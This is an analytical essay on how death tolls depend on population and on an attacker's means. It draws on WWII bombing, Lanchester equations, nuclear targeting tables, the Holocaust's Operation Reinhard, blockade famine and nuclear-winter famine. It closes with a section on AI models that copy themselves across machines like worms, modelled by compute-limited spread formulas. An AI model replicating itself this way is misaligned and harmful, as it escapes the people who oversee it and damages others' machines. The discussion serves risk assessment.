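The tonnage of bombs dropped depends largely on the attacker's means and the defender's guns and fighters. In the Second World War, doubling the population of German cities would not have given the Allies more bombers. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, the official American study of the air war, reports that the Allies dropped almost 2.7 million tons of bombs in the European war on more than 1.44 million bomber flights, a little under two tons per flight. At their peak, the Allied combat commands had some 28,000 combat planes and 1.3 million men. The Americans and British lost more than 40,000 aircraft and 158,546 airmen, about one airman for every 17 tons dropped.

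Deaths per ton of bombs depend on the place bombed as well as on the bomb. They are roughly the product of the share of bombs that land on built-up areas, the area over which one ton can kill, the number of people per square kilometre in those built-up areas, and the share of people within the lethal area who are not protected by shelter.

In night raids on large British cities, one metric ton of high explosive killed four to five people and injured ten to fifteen, according to *Arithmetic of Stress*, a chapter of Richard Titmuss's official history of wartime social policy. At 4.5 deaths per ton, each ton dropped on a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre would kill as many people as live on 900 square metres, about the area of two basketball courts.

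Titmuss found that casualties per ton of bombs were much lower even a few miles from the centre of London, where fewer people lived. Daylight raids between 1940 and 1943 caused roughly 50% more casualties per ton than night raids. By day, people were crowded into factories and offices or out in the streets, while at night they were spread more thinly over the target, in shelters in and around their homes.

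Weather also affected how many people the bombing killed. *The Blitz* puts deaths in Britain at 41,480 between September 1940 and May 1941, with 6,968 in September but only 859 in February, when poor flying weather hampered the bombers. Britain's population hardly changed between those two months.

Accuracy can make an even larger difference. German bombers dropped 58,000 tonnes in 1940 and 1941 and killed roughly 0.7 people per tonne. The Royal Air Force dropped 50,000 tonnes on Europe in the same period and killed about 4,950 people in Germany, or 0.1 per tonne, although Germany had more people than Britain. The British figure is lower partly because some of the bombs fell on occupied countries, but also because crews struggled to find German cities in the dark. A British review of bombing photographs in 1941 found that only about a third of the crews that claimed to have attacked their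 target had come within five miles of it.

### Britain, Germany and Japan

The historian Richard Overy estimates that bombing killed around 600,000 European civilians between 1939 and 1945. The Allies dropped 2.7 million tons of bombs in Europe, about half of them on Germany, and most estimates of civilian deaths there are between 300,000 and 400,000. American aircraft dropped only about 160,000 tons on Japan's home islands but killed about 330,000 people, according to a commonly cited official estimate that includes deaths from the two atomic bombs.

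The Japanese figure may well be too low. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, writes in *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* that the atomic bombs had killed more than 210,000 people by the end of 1945. That would leave about 120,000 deaths for all other raids on Japan combined, and the NRDC attributes 83,000 deaths to just one of them, the firebombing of Tokyo on 9–10 March 1945.

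| Attack | Tons of bombs | Civilians killed | Deaths per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Britain, whole war | 71,000 | 60,000 | 0.85 |
| By Britain on Germany, 1940–41 | 50,000 (all of Europe) | 4,950 | 0.1 |
| On Germany, whole war | 1.36 million | 300,000–400,000 | 0.2–0.3 |
| On Japan, whole war | 160,000 | 330,000 | 2 |
| On Tokyo, 9–10 March 1945 | 1,700 | 83,000 | 49 |

These figures mix metric tons with US short tons, which are about 10% lighter, but this hardly affects the comparison. Germany and Japan each had roughly 70 to 80 million people, yet a ton of bombs killed seven to ten times as many people in Japan as in Germany.

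Fire explains much of the Tokyo figure. The bombers dropped incendiaries, and the flames spread through crowded districts of wooden houses, killing people the bombs had not hit. Such a raid is partly a self-propagating harm, because one burning house can set fire to the next. Its death toll depends on the wind and how close together the houses are, as well as on the tonnage of bombs.

The British death count is fairly reliable. Hansard's *Enemy Bombing Raids* records the Home Secretary, Herbert Morrison, telling Parliament that enemy action had left 57,468 civilians dead or missing by the end of September 1944, which is close to Titmuss's 60,000 for the whole war. The tonnage is much less certain. According to *Appendix 7* of Titmuss's history, officials calculated it by multiplying an estimated number of German flights by an assumed bomb load. German claims add up to about 174,000 tons,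 which would lower the British average from 0.85 deaths per ton to about 0.34.

### The British forecast of casualties

Before the Second World War, British officials expected each ton of bombs to do far more harm than it did. *The Expected Consequences*, an earlier chapter by Titmuss, traces their forecast to 1924, when the Air Staff assumed 50 casualties (killed and injured) per ton based on German raids in 1917 and 1918. Those raids were a small sample. *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015) counts 836 deaths in 52 raids by the main German bomber squadron, including 162 from one attack on London by 20 aircraft on 13 June 1917.

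In the late 1930s the Air Raid Precautions Department raised the figure to 72 casualties per ton, because 42 tons of bombs had reportedly caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona in March 1938, including 1,000 deaths. By then most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the older figure of 50 had come from, but they kept multiplying it by the Air Staff's rising estimates of German bomb tonnage. One 1937 planning assumption was that 60 days of bombing might kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms.

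During the whole war, bombs, flying bombs and rockets killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain and injured 235,000. If each of the 71,000 tons had caused 50 casualties, a third of them fatal as the planners suggested, about 1.2 million people would have died, 20 times the actual toll. Even in the large cities, a ton killed four to five people instead of 17, which explains a factor of nearly four in this overestimate. The remaining factor of about five probably reflects bombs that fell on small towns, villages and open country.

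The planners also overestimated how heavily Germany would bomb London. They thought it might drop 3,500 tons on the city in the first day and close to 10,000 in a fortnight, but piloted aircraft didn't drop that much on London in the entire war. But the planners underestimated the damage to housing. In a large city, one ton destroyed about ten houses and made another 25 temporarily uninhabitable, which was worse than anyone had expected. This suggests that the planners misjudged how exposed people would be more than they misjudged the power of the explosive.

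Adjusting the old casualty rate for population would have made the forecast worse. Greater London grew by perhaps a fifth between the wars, so the adjustment would have raised the forecast from 50 casualties per ton to about 60. The observed rate in London and other large cities in 1940 and 1941 was between 15 and 20. Government shelters and evacuation, the switch to night raids and the weakness of the original sample all mattered more than the size of London's population.

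### Aimed fire and area fire

During the First World War, Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, and M. Osipov, in Russia, independently devised equations for the rate at which opposing forces destroy each other. These equations help to show when the number of targets affects the death toll. Lanchester used one equation for each army because casualties on one side weaken its return fire. Civilians do not fire back, so one equation is enough for an attack on them. Let N be the number of people still alive in the target area, S the number of shooters and A the area in square kilometres.

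Under aimed fire, each shooter picks out a target, hits it and moves to the next. If each kills c people a day,

dN/dt = −c × S

The toll does not depend on the population, N. A hundred snipers who each hit two people a day will hit 200 a day whether the town has 10,000 people or 20,000, so the toll elasticity, b, is 0.

Under area fire, the shooters aim at a place and not at a person. If each makes k square kilometres deadly per day, the losses depend on how many people are in those k square kilometres:

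dN/dt = −k × S × N/A

Suppose 100 guns shell a town of 10,000 people living on 10 square kilometres, and each gun makes a thousandth of a square kilometre deadly per day. About 100 people die on the first day. If the population doubles within the same area, about 200 die. If the area doubles too, the density stays the same and about 100 die. The elasticity of deaths with respect to population, b, is therefore 1 for a town that grows denser and 0 for one that spreads out at the same density.

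Most towns become denser and also spread out as they grow. If a city doubles its population while covering 60% more ground, its density rises by 25% and b is about 0.32. Poor accuracy can raise b somewhat even when density stays constant, because bombs that would have landed in fields now land in new suburbs.

Aimed fire also has a b above 0 when targets are hard to find. A sniper who spends the day searching will find more victims in a larger population, so b moves towards 1, while one who already sees a target every few seconds will hit no more people in a larger crowd.

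The war in Ukraine has involved both area fire and aimed fire. Gunners who shell a treeline or a town use area fire, and their supply of shells limits what they can do. Ukrainian batteries had to ration shells in the winter of 2023–24, when American deliveries stalled. An operator who steers a small explosive drone onto a soldier or a car uses aimed fire, and each drone usually strikes one target. The toll of such attacks depends mainly on the supply of drones and trained operators (unless autonomous weapons replace the operators) and on how well the other side jams the radio links. A larger population in Kyiv would not increase the number of drones at the front.

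Real battles rarely follow either equation closely. Soldiers under shellfire dig in or spread out, so the density that made the fire deadly does not last. Commanders also move their guns to where there are the most targets.

### Saturation

An attacker with enough weapons eventually runs short of people to kill. Let K, the capacity, be the number of people a set of weapons could kill if it never struck the same person twice. Suppose the weapons deliver K lethal strikes, each hitting one of N people at random, whether or not that person is already dead.

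The chance that a particular strike misses a given person is 1 − 1/N. The chance that all K strikes miss is (1 − 1/N)^K, which is very close to exp(−K/N) when N is large. This is the share of people who survive, so

D = N × (1 − exp(−K/N))

The reasoning is the same as in the final-size equation for epidemics, except that K comes from the attacker's means.

When K is much smaller than N, almost every strike finds a new victim and D is close to K. When K is much larger than N, almost everyone dies and D is close to N. Differentiating the formula with K held constant gives the toll elasticity:

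b = 1 − (K/N) / (exp(K/N) − 1)

| K/N | Share of people killed | Share of strikes that hit someone already dead | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 63% | 37% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 95% | 68% | 0.84 |

A million random strikes on a million people would kill about 632,000. The same million strikes on two million people would kill about 787,000, or 25% more, because fewer strikes would hit people who were already dead. Saturation therefore happens gradually, and a capacity-limited harm can have a sizeable b well before it has killed everyone within reach.

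It makes sense to hold K constant when each strike hits one person. But when area fire hits a town that has grown denser, each bomb falls among more people, so K rises with N. If K rises in proportion to N, K/N stays the same and b is 1, whether the attack kills 1% of the town or 95%.

Random targeting is a poor assumption when the attacker can tell who is still alive. Perfectly aimed strikes would waste nothing, so D would equal K or N, whichever is smaller, and the elasticity would jump from 0 to 1 when the population falls below the capacity. The formula fails in the opposite direction when crews repeatedly bomb the same burning district, because they waste more strikes than random targeting would. It also fails when each weapon can kill a whole crowd and planners target the biggest crowds first, as American nuclear war planners did.

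### Soviet deaths by number of warheads

In a late 1964 memorandum for President Lyndon Johnson, the US Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara considered how many nuclear weapons the United States needed to deter the Soviet Union. The United States had to be able to destroy Soviet society even after a surprise attack on its own forces, a capability he called "assured destruction". He judged that killing about a quarter of the Soviet population and destroying two-thirds of Soviet industry would be enough.

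McNamara's staff estimated the deaths from different numbers of one-megaton warheads, assuming a Soviet population of 240 million with little protection from fallout. The NRDC reprints the results. The last column here gives the additional deaths per additional warhead in each row.

| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population | Deaths per additional warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
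| 100 | 25 | 11% | 250,000 |
| 200 | 46 | 19% | 210,000 |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 65,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 45% | 38,000 |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 23,000 |

The number of people each warhead kills falls by about nine-tenths from the top of the table to the bottom. McNamara explained that the attackers would have to target smaller and smaller cities, each of which still required one warhead. Beyond about 850 warheads, they would be attacking places with fewer than 20,000 people.

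Deaths per added warhead fall faster here than the random formula predicts. If the first 100 warheads kill 25 million of 240 million people, the formula gives about 199 million deaths for 1,600 warheads. The planners' figure was 118 million, because the first warheads had already hit the largest cities and many of the remaining people lived in small towns or the countryside.

The table varies the number of warheads and keeps the population constant, so it does not give b directly. We can calculate b if we assume that deaths would have doubled if the Soviet Union had had twice as many cities of every size and the United States had delivered twice as many warheads. The elasticities of deaths with respect to population and warheads then add up to 1, so b is 1 minus the percentage by which deaths rise when the number of warheads rises by 1 percent.

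Deaths rise by 84% when an attack grows from 100 to 200 warheads, which implies a b of about 0.12. The implied b is about 0.44 between 200 and 400 warheads, 0.53 between 400 and 800, and 0.67 between 800 and 1,600. A small attack would therefore kill nearly the same number of people in a country with more cities, because the attackers would not have enough warheads to hit the additional cities. A large attack would kill considerably more, because the attackers could hit additional cities instead of small towns.

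These values apply only if the extra people live in extra cities. If the existing cities had doubled in density instead, each warhead would have killed about twice as many people and b would have been 1 throughout. If the extra people had settled in remote villages, b would have been close to 0, apart from deaths from fallout.

McNamara estimated that a Soviet attack with a hundred ten-megaton warheads would kill 88 million Americans, or 42% of a population of 210 million, although the United States had fewer people than the Soviet Union. The larger warheads explain part of the higher toll. The area a blast destroys grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its yield, so a warhead with ten times the yield destroys about 4.6 times the area. But McNamara attributed the high toll more to the heavy concentration of Americans in large cities. In his tables, the ten largest American cities held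 about a quarter of the country's population, while the ten largest Soviet cities held about 8%.

Shelters and evacuation would have lowered the death toll for the same number of weapons and people. By McNamara's figures, a nationwide Soviet programme of fallout shelters would have cut deaths in a 400-warhead attack from 68 million to 51 million. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* reports later government estimates of 50 to 100 million Soviet deaths if people stayed where they were. One of the studies behind that range estimated 23 to 34 million deaths if they evacuated.

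An attacker can also target evacuees. In a classified 1979 report quoted by the NRDC, the contractor Science Applications argued that if the United States meant to target the Soviet population, it should find the evacuees and aim at them. The contractor warned that this could divert weapons from cities and industry. Evacuation would have reduced the deaths per warhead, but would not necessarily have put the evacuees out of reach.

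The same report used a shorthand for city attacks that closely resembles the saturation formula. If Q is the chance that a person in a city survives one weapon, n weapons kill a share 1 − Q^k of the population, where k increases with n. Setting k equal to n describes random targeting, with each weapon acting independently. In that case, if one weapon kills 30% of a city and leaves 70% alive, a second leaves 49% and a third leaves 34%. The planners adjusted k because people are not spread evenly across a city and successive weapons destroy overlapping areas.

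All such figures depend heavily on the model used. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on American strategy in the 1960s cites later Pentagon studies in which 100 one-megaton warheads kill 37 million Soviet citizens instead of 25 million, and 200 kill 21% of the population instead of 19%. By the same calculation as before, the later figures imply a b of about 0.5 between 100 and 200 warheads, compared with 0.12 in the 1964 table. Both sets show diminishing returns, but differ in how soon they set in. Neither includes deaths from nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that smoke from burning cities might cause.

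### The limit of reachable victims in Operation Reinhard

The nuclear tables are calculations about a hypothetical war, but Operation Reinhard, the German campaign of 1942–43 to murder the Jews of German-occupied Poland, is a historical case. The Germans and their collaborators murdered about 1.7 million people, most of them in the gas chambers of Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka. The killing may have slowed because few victims were left within reach.

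The Nazis destroyed nearly all records of the murders. In *Quantifying the Holocaust* (2019), the mathematical biologist Lewi Stone reconstructed the pace of the killing from the historian Yitzhak Arad's data on trains to the camps. Stone found that the Nazis murdered more than 1.47 million Jews in a surge of about 100 days, more than a quarter of all the Jews they killed during the war.

In the Scientific American interview *A Biologist Reconstructs the Grotesque Efficiency of the Nazis’ Killing Machine*, Stone estimated that the Nazis murdered about 15,000 people a day from August to October 1942, including those shot outside the camps. The surge followed Hitler's July order to speed up the operation. Trains emptied one area after another of its Jewish communities, and Stone concluded that the killing slowed only as the victims ran out.

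This killing was targeted and wasted almost no capacity, so the random formula does not apply. Trains, guards and gas chambers limited how many people the Nazis could murder in a day. But over the whole campaign, the number of Jews within reach appears to have been the tighter limit. Operation Reinhard lasted 21 months. At 15,000 murders a day, it could have killed more than nine million people in that time, over five times the number it did kill. Nobody knows whether the Nazis could have kept up that pace, but a fifth of it would have been enough to reach the actual toll.

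The elasticity therefore depends on the period. During the 100 days of the surge, a larger Jewish population in Poland might not have raised the toll much, because the trains and camps were already working at an extreme pace. Over 21 months, it probably would have raised the toll almost in proportion (b near 1). The population at risk is the Jews whom the Nazis could reach, and growth in the rest of Poland's population would not have had the same effect.

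Stone thinks the campaign could have continued at the same pace if more victims had been living in German-occupied Poland, according to the SA Jewish Report, a South African newspaper. The train records fit this view but cannot prove it, because they show only when the transports stopped, and a shortage of rolling stock or a change of orders could also have stopped them. The closure of the camps supports Stone's view. *Genetic and phylogeographic evidence for Jewish Holocaust victims* notes that the three camps served only for mass murder and that the Nazis closed them after they had fulfilled that purpose.

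Average killing rates can hide this kind of limit. Geggel interviewed the historian Christopher Browning about Stone's findings for *1.32 Million Jews Were Killed in Just Three Months During the Holocaust*, and Browning distinguished average rates from peak rates. The Rwandan genocide of 1994, with about 8,000 murders a day for 100 days, had a higher average rate than the four main years of the Holocaust but a lower peak than the surge of 1942. The peak is the better guide to capacity because an average also includes the months when the killers had few people left within reach.

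The Nazis then widened their reach by deporting Jews from other parts of Europe to Auschwitz-Birkenau, where the killing rate was exceptionally high in 1944. Because of the railways, the population at risk included people hundreds of kilometres away.

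## Why war deaths can rise with population all the same

Large countries have generally lost more people in their wars than small countries, and far more than tribes or villages, even though a fixed stock of weapons may kill about as many people in a large country as in a small one. Injuries from shells don't spread from person to person as measles does, so something else must connect the death toll to the population.

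War deaths can rise with population for two likely reasons. States recruited soldiers and arms workers from their own populations and paid them out of taxes, so a larger population usually meant a larger capacity to kill. Wars also cut people off from food and medicine, even far from the fighting, and the number who die as a result depends on how many people need those supplies.

In both cases, an exponent fitted to past wars can differ from the toll elasticity, b, because armies and weapons changed along with population.

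### Armies built from people

Suppose two countries of 10 million people each field an army of 500,000, and each soldier kills an average of 0.2 people on the other side. The war kills 200,000 people. If both the populations and the armies double, it kills 400,000. If the populations double but a shortage of rifles keeps each army at 500,000, it still kills 200,000, because under aimed fire the toll depends on the number of shooters. The elasticity b is 0 in both cases, but a researcher who compared the small countries with large ones whose armies had also doubled would fit an exponent of 1.

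Oka, Kissel and colleagues (2017) measured these links separately in *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties*. Their "war group" is everyone involved in a society's conflict-related activities, from a raiding party to a national army, and their "casualties" are deaths only, including civilian deaths. They fitted power laws, in which one quantity is proportional to another raised to a constant exponent.

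| Relationship | Data | Exponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| War-group size to population | 295 societies | 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.93 |
| Deaths to war-group size | 430 conflicts | 1.18 | 1.12 to 1.25 |
| National deaths to population, both world wars | 65 national tolls | 0.82 | 0.61 to 1.03 |
| Deaths to population, smaller US and British conflicts | 47 tolls | −0.31 | −1.32 to 0.71 |

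By these figures, a society with ten times the population has a war group about seven times as large. A state has to train, arm, feed, clothe and house its soldiers, which limits how many it can keep. In *Violence a matter of scale, not quantity, researchers show* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2017), Oka explains that a small society can commit 40% of its people to fighting, but a state of 10 million could not support an army of 4 million.

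The exponent of 0.86 depends partly on which societies are compared. It is 0.96 both among the 18 small-scale societies and among the 277 states, so within each group armies grow almost in proportion to population. The pooled exponent is lower because small societies commit a larger share of their people to fighting. But researchers observed those societies during active conflict, while 95 of the states were neither fighting nor preparing to fight. When Oka and colleagues compared the small societies only with states that had conscription or were at war, they found no significant difference in how heavily the two groups invested in conflict.

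A war group ten times as large is associated with about 15 times as many deaths. Oka and colleagues had expected deaths per member to fall as groups grew, because large armies employ many support staff who rarely come under fire. They suggest that more effective weapons might explain the result, but think it more likely that wars between large societies kill many civilians by destroying the infrastructure that keeps them alive.

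### How the exponents combine

If war-group size, W, grows as P^0.86, where P is the population, and deaths, C, grow as W^1.18, then

C grows as P^(0.86 × 1.18) = P^1.01

Doubling the population multiplies the size of the war group by 1.82, which in turn multiplies deaths by 2.02. Scaling up an old death toll in proportion to population would therefore give nearly the right answer, even though population affects deaths here only by enlarging the war group.

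Population could also affect deaths directly, for example if shells killed more people in more crowded towns. Suppose deaths grow as W^1.18 × P^d, where W is army size and P is population. Then d is the toll elasticity with army size held constant. A researcher who plotted deaths against population alone would find an exponent of d + 1.01, because larger populations also tend to have larger armies.

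Oka and colleagues conclude that population does not drive casualties directly, or equivalently that d is 0. The smaller American and British conflicts support this conclusion. Governments sent only part of their forces to these wars, so the number of troops at risk had little to do with the population at home, and deaths showed no significant correlation with it. The confidence interval excludes proportional growth but includes an exponent of 0.5. A regression that included both army size and population would be a more direct test than the exponents in the table, each of which relates deaths or war-group size to a single variable.

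Multiplying the two exponents also combines different kinds of data, because the first describes all the forces a society maintains and the second describes the forces in a particular conflict. The world wars provide a rough check, since most of the countries involved committed much of their population and industry. The exponent for those wars is 0.82, with an interval that just includes 1.01.

### Falk and Hildebolt's comparison with chimpanzees

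The anthropologists Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt had published a similar comparison two months earlier. They collected annual war deaths for 11 chimpanzee communities, 24 human groups without states, and the countries that fought in the two world wars (19 in the first and 22 in the second). Among chimpanzees, the number killed by outsiders was unrelated to community size. In the human groups, deaths rose with population, but less than proportionally. Godfrey (2019), in *Challenging Steven Pinker’s Better Angels View of Human Nature*, quotes their conclusion that war deaths scaled "nearly identically" with population in non-state societies and in both world wars.

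Press coverage made the increase sound steeper than it was. The Scientific American article *Steven Pinker* describes war deaths as rising by more than population growth would predict, but also reports that larger societies lose a smaller share of their people. If the share falls as population grows, deaths must grow more slowly than population, which means the exponent is below 1. Falk attributes the falling share to small groups being more vulnerable to outsiders, as a person alone in a dark alley is more vulnerable than one in a football crowd.

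Pinker dismissed the analysis as "mindless curve-fitting". He pointed out that the Soviet Union lost far more people than India in the Second World War because Hitler invaded it, while India was thousands of miles from the main theatres. He also argued that deaths in Falk and Hildebolt's First World War data fell as population rose. Oka and colleagues found a positive exponent for that war, 0.62, but from only 20 countries and with an interval of 0.14 to 1.15.

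His point about geography also applies to Oka and colleagues' world-war data. Population accounts for about half of the variation in national death tolls, measured on a logarithmic scale, so invasion routes and alliances could explain much of the rest.

Another weakness of comparing countries within one war is that national tolls can rise with national population even when the war's total toll does not. Suppose the supply of shells fixes the total at ten million deaths, and larger countries hold longer stretches of the front. The larger countries will suffer more of those deaths, but if every country's population doubled and the supply of shells stayed the same, the war would still kill ten million.

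The wide range of population sizes also makes some correlation inevitable. A village of 300 people cannot lose 100,000, so deaths will rise with population in any plot that runs from villages to empires. This is why the correlation can be strong across all human societies but absent among the smaller wars of two large states.

The death tolls of modern wars vary far more than populations do. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) gives a median of 7,900 battle deaths for 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003. The Second World War had 16.6 million, more than 2,000 times as many, while world population grew only about sixfold over that period. Researchers have explained little of this variation. Factors associated with the outbreak of civil wars correlate poorly with the wars' severity, and even a war's duration correlates only weakly with its battle deaths.

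### Deaths from hunger and disease

In some wars, most victims die without being hit by a weapon. In 1967 the region of Biafra tried to secede from Nigeria, and federal forces blockaded it until it surrendered in 1970. According to Oka and colleagues, about 150,000 people fought in the war, and 50,000 to 75,000 of them died. The total toll was around a million. The other victims were civilians, mainly older men, women and children, who died as food ran short and public health services collapsed. That is 12 to 19 civilian deaths for every combatant death, although estimates of the total toll vary widely.

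A simple model shows why such deaths depend on population. Let F be the number of people that the available food can keep alive, and N the number who need it. If N is larger than F and the food goes to as many people as it can sustain, then

D = N − F

and, with F held constant, b = N/(N − F), which is always above 1. If 10 million people live in a blockaded region with food for 9 million, 1 million die. If the region had 10.1 million people and the same food, 1.1 million would die, so 1% more people would mean 10% more deaths.

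If the additional people produce as much food per person as everyone else, the same share of the population starves, so deaths rise in proportion to population and b is 1. If there is enough food for more people than the population contains (F exceeds N), nobody has to starve, and a slightly larger population makes no difference. Deaths from epidemics among hungry or displaced people scale with population as other deaths from contagious disease do, with b near 1 for an outbreak that spreads widely.

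The elasticity (b) of a war's total toll is the average of the elasticities of its parts, weighted by the number of deaths in each. If b was 0 for combatant deaths in Biafra and 1 for civilian deaths, it was about 0.93 to 0.95 for the war as a whole. The toll would then have grown almost in proportion to the number of people behind the blockade, even with the same number of soldiers and guns.

### Famine after nuclear war

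Nuclear war could produce the same effect worldwide. Burning cities would release soot. If enough of it reached the stratosphere, where rain couldn't wash it out, it could dim sunlight and cool the planet for years. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues (2022) that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

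Xia and colleagues used a climate model to work out how assumed amounts of soot would change temperature, rainfall and sunlight. They fed these changes into models of crops and fisheries, then calculated how many people each country could feed in the second year after the war. The table gives four of their six soot scenarios. The first three are wars between India and Pakistan. In the last, the United States and its allies fight Russia, and warheads also hit China, Japan, France, Germany and the United Kingdom.

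| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads on urban targets | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food after two years (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 | 255 |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 | 1,426 |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 | 2,512 |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 | 5,341 |

Famine endangers 9 to 15 times as many people as the explosions kill. The two columns overlap slightly because the calculation still counts people killed by the explosions among those who need food.

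In the largest scenario, crop production falls by about 90% after three to four years, and food remains for only about 1.36 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the countries studied. If those countries had 10% more people, all in places already short of food, but the same harvests after the war, the number without food would rise by 12.5%, from 5.34 billion to about 6.01 billion. This implies a b of about 1.25. If pre-war farming had grown at the same rate as population, b would be closer to 1.

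The number of warheads is the same in both calculations. A family that moved to a remote region would add nothing to the direct deaths, but it would still need food. The explosions endanger people near the targets, while the famine endangers everyone who depends on the affected harvests, which in the largest scenario is most of humanity. Australia, where wheat does relatively well in the model, is one exception.

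These death estimates depend heavily on what people do with the remaining food. The table assumes that international trade stops, that people eat all stored food in the first year, that they eat half of the grain that would normally go to livestock, and that nobody switches to hardier crops or builds greenhouses. Even without any soot, stopping trade would leave about 5% of people, or roughly 350 million, without enough food if harvests and livestock feeding stayed normal. That is more than in the smallest war scenario. With 47 million tonnes of soot, 2.5 billion people would go without food under the table's assumptions. But there would be enough for everyone if people ate all the crops normally fed to livestock, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally worldwide.

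The soot estimates are also disputed. *Extinction of the human species* contrasts Xia and colleagues' results with those of Reisner and colleagues, who predict that fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, writes that the studies largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cause severe cooling, but disagree on whether that much would get there. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe effects, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have generally been sceptical. Ross argues that the laboratories' institutional interests have shaped their judgement, but accepts that many of the uncertainties are real.

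The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviews this research without any new modelling. It lists fires and their emissions, along with the human response, among the most uncertain steps. Researchers know little about how much burnable material modern cities contain, and past urban fires may be a poor guide because building materials and fire safety standards have changed. According to the review, a country at war is more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it. The review's scenario for a large war has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as Xia and colleagues' largest. A United Nations scientific panel is due to report on the subject in 2027.

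Less soot would lower the famine toll and could also change how that toll depends on population. If harvests fell by less than the world's surplus and countries shared food, nobody would starve, even if the population were somewhat larger. Once the surplus ran out, each additional person would mean about one more death unless the food supply grew to match. Growing cities could also worsen the shortage, because fires would have more to burn and would produce more soot.

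### Reading an exponent fitted to past wars

An exponent fitted to historical tolls combines at least three effects: the direct effect of having more people under fire, the growth of armies with population, and indirect deaths. If a share s of the deaths is indirect, with an elasticity of b_i, then

fitted exponent = (1 − s) × (d + X × Y) + s × b_i

where X is the exponent linking army size to population and Y the one linking violent deaths to army size. Very different wars can have the same fitted exponent. If all deaths are violent, d is 0 and X × Y is 1, the result is 1. It is also 1 if hunger causes every death and b_i is 1.

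If armies stopped growing with population, X would become 0. The exponent would then fall from 1 to 0 in the war with only violent deaths but stay at 1 in the war with only hunger deaths. In a war with equal numbers of violent and indirect deaths, it would fall to 0.5, so doubling the population would multiply the total toll by about 1.4 instead of 2.

The available data rarely let researchers separate these effects. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* warns that recorded battle deaths probably measure different things in different wars and mix direct with indirect deaths, so s is often unknown. Technology has also changed how many people states can mobilise, so X may differ between 1820 and 1940. Oka and colleagues' Y has a similar problem because their death counts include civilians who starved. Some of the faster-than-proportional growth they attribute to army size may belong in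 the indirect term.

Total deaths across many wars also depend on how many wars there are. In *Population and Civil War*, Acemoglu, Fergusson and Johnson (2017) studied countries where new medicines and public health measures in the 1940s sharply reduced deaths from infectious disease. Countries with higher initial death rates from these diseases had larger increases in population and, over the next 40 years, in social conflict. This suggests that population growth can lead to more fighting, but it doesn't show that a given war kills more people.

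We therefore cannot apply an exponent of about 1 from the age of mass armies to a force whose capacity no longer depends on recruits. If factories build autonomous weapons and computing power directs them, the army term must depend on the supply of machines and compute, which can grow while population stays the same. The direct and indirect terms still depend on population, because each bomb could hit more people in a larger population, and an attack that ruined harvests or cut off medicine could kill more people where more relied on them.

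## AI that copies itself: worms and replicating models

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without human help. Like an epidemic, it is a self-propagating harm, but the population at risk is machines. The number of machines can grow quickly even when the number of people doesn't.

Older worms were tiny programs that almost any vulnerable machine could run. A worm that carries an AI model needs a way into each machine and enough compute to run the model, so it can run short of compute while many vulnerable machines remain uninfected.

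For a worm, the toll elasticity b can describe how the number of infected machines changes with the number of vulnerable ones. The resulting death toll depends on what the infected machines do.

### Code Red and Slammer

The Code Red worm spread among web servers running Microsoft software in July 2001. Each infected server tried internet addresses at random and infected any vulnerable server it reached. The worm infected about 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours. The number of infected machines doubled roughly every 37 minutes at first, then levelled off as uninfected targets became scarce.

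Random searching makes a worm's speed depend on how many machines are vulnerable. The worm had about 4.3 billion (2^32) possible addresses to search. If N of them belong to vulnerable machines and an infected machine tries s addresses per second, the number of vulnerable machines it finds per second is

s × N / 2^32

With twice as many vulnerable servers, each infected one finds targets twice as often. This is density-dependent transmission, which is rare in human diseases.

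If such a worm runs its course, b is about 1, but if engineers stop it early, b can be much higher. Suppose the number of infected servers doubles five times, from 1 to 32, before engineers stop the worm. With twice as many vulnerable servers, the number would double ten times in the same period and reach 1,024, so b would be 5.

Slammer, a worm that attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003, initially doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within about three minutes, growth slowed because traffic from the infected machines had filled their network links. The worm still reached about 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, so bandwidth limited its speed much more than its final toll of about 75,000 machines. Code Red had spread far more slowly but infected nearly five times as many machines, because more machines ran the software it attacked.

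Individual hackers regularly launched worms between 1998 and 2005, according to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026). These worms infected from thousands to tens of millions of machines. Better security has since made such attacks much harder.

### How compute can limit a worm

Code Red and Slammer each used one fixed method of attack, so one patch could remove a machine from the population at risk. An AI model can look for a different weakness on each machine, which widens that population, but it needs far more computing power than a conventional worm. The newsletter Import AI (2025) described a prototype of AI-driven malware that worked without an outside server. The prototype was practical only on high-end workstations and new PCs with AI chips, because most computers could not run its model.

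Suppose that a worm relies for its reasoning on captured machines with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. Let G be the number of these machines, m the number of active copies of the worm that each can support, and a the number of machines that each active copy takes over per day while targets are plentiful. The number of machines the worm takes over per day is then at most

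a × m × G

The infection can grow exponentially if G grows with it. If G stays constant, the worm gains the same number of machines each day, no matter how many are vulnerable.

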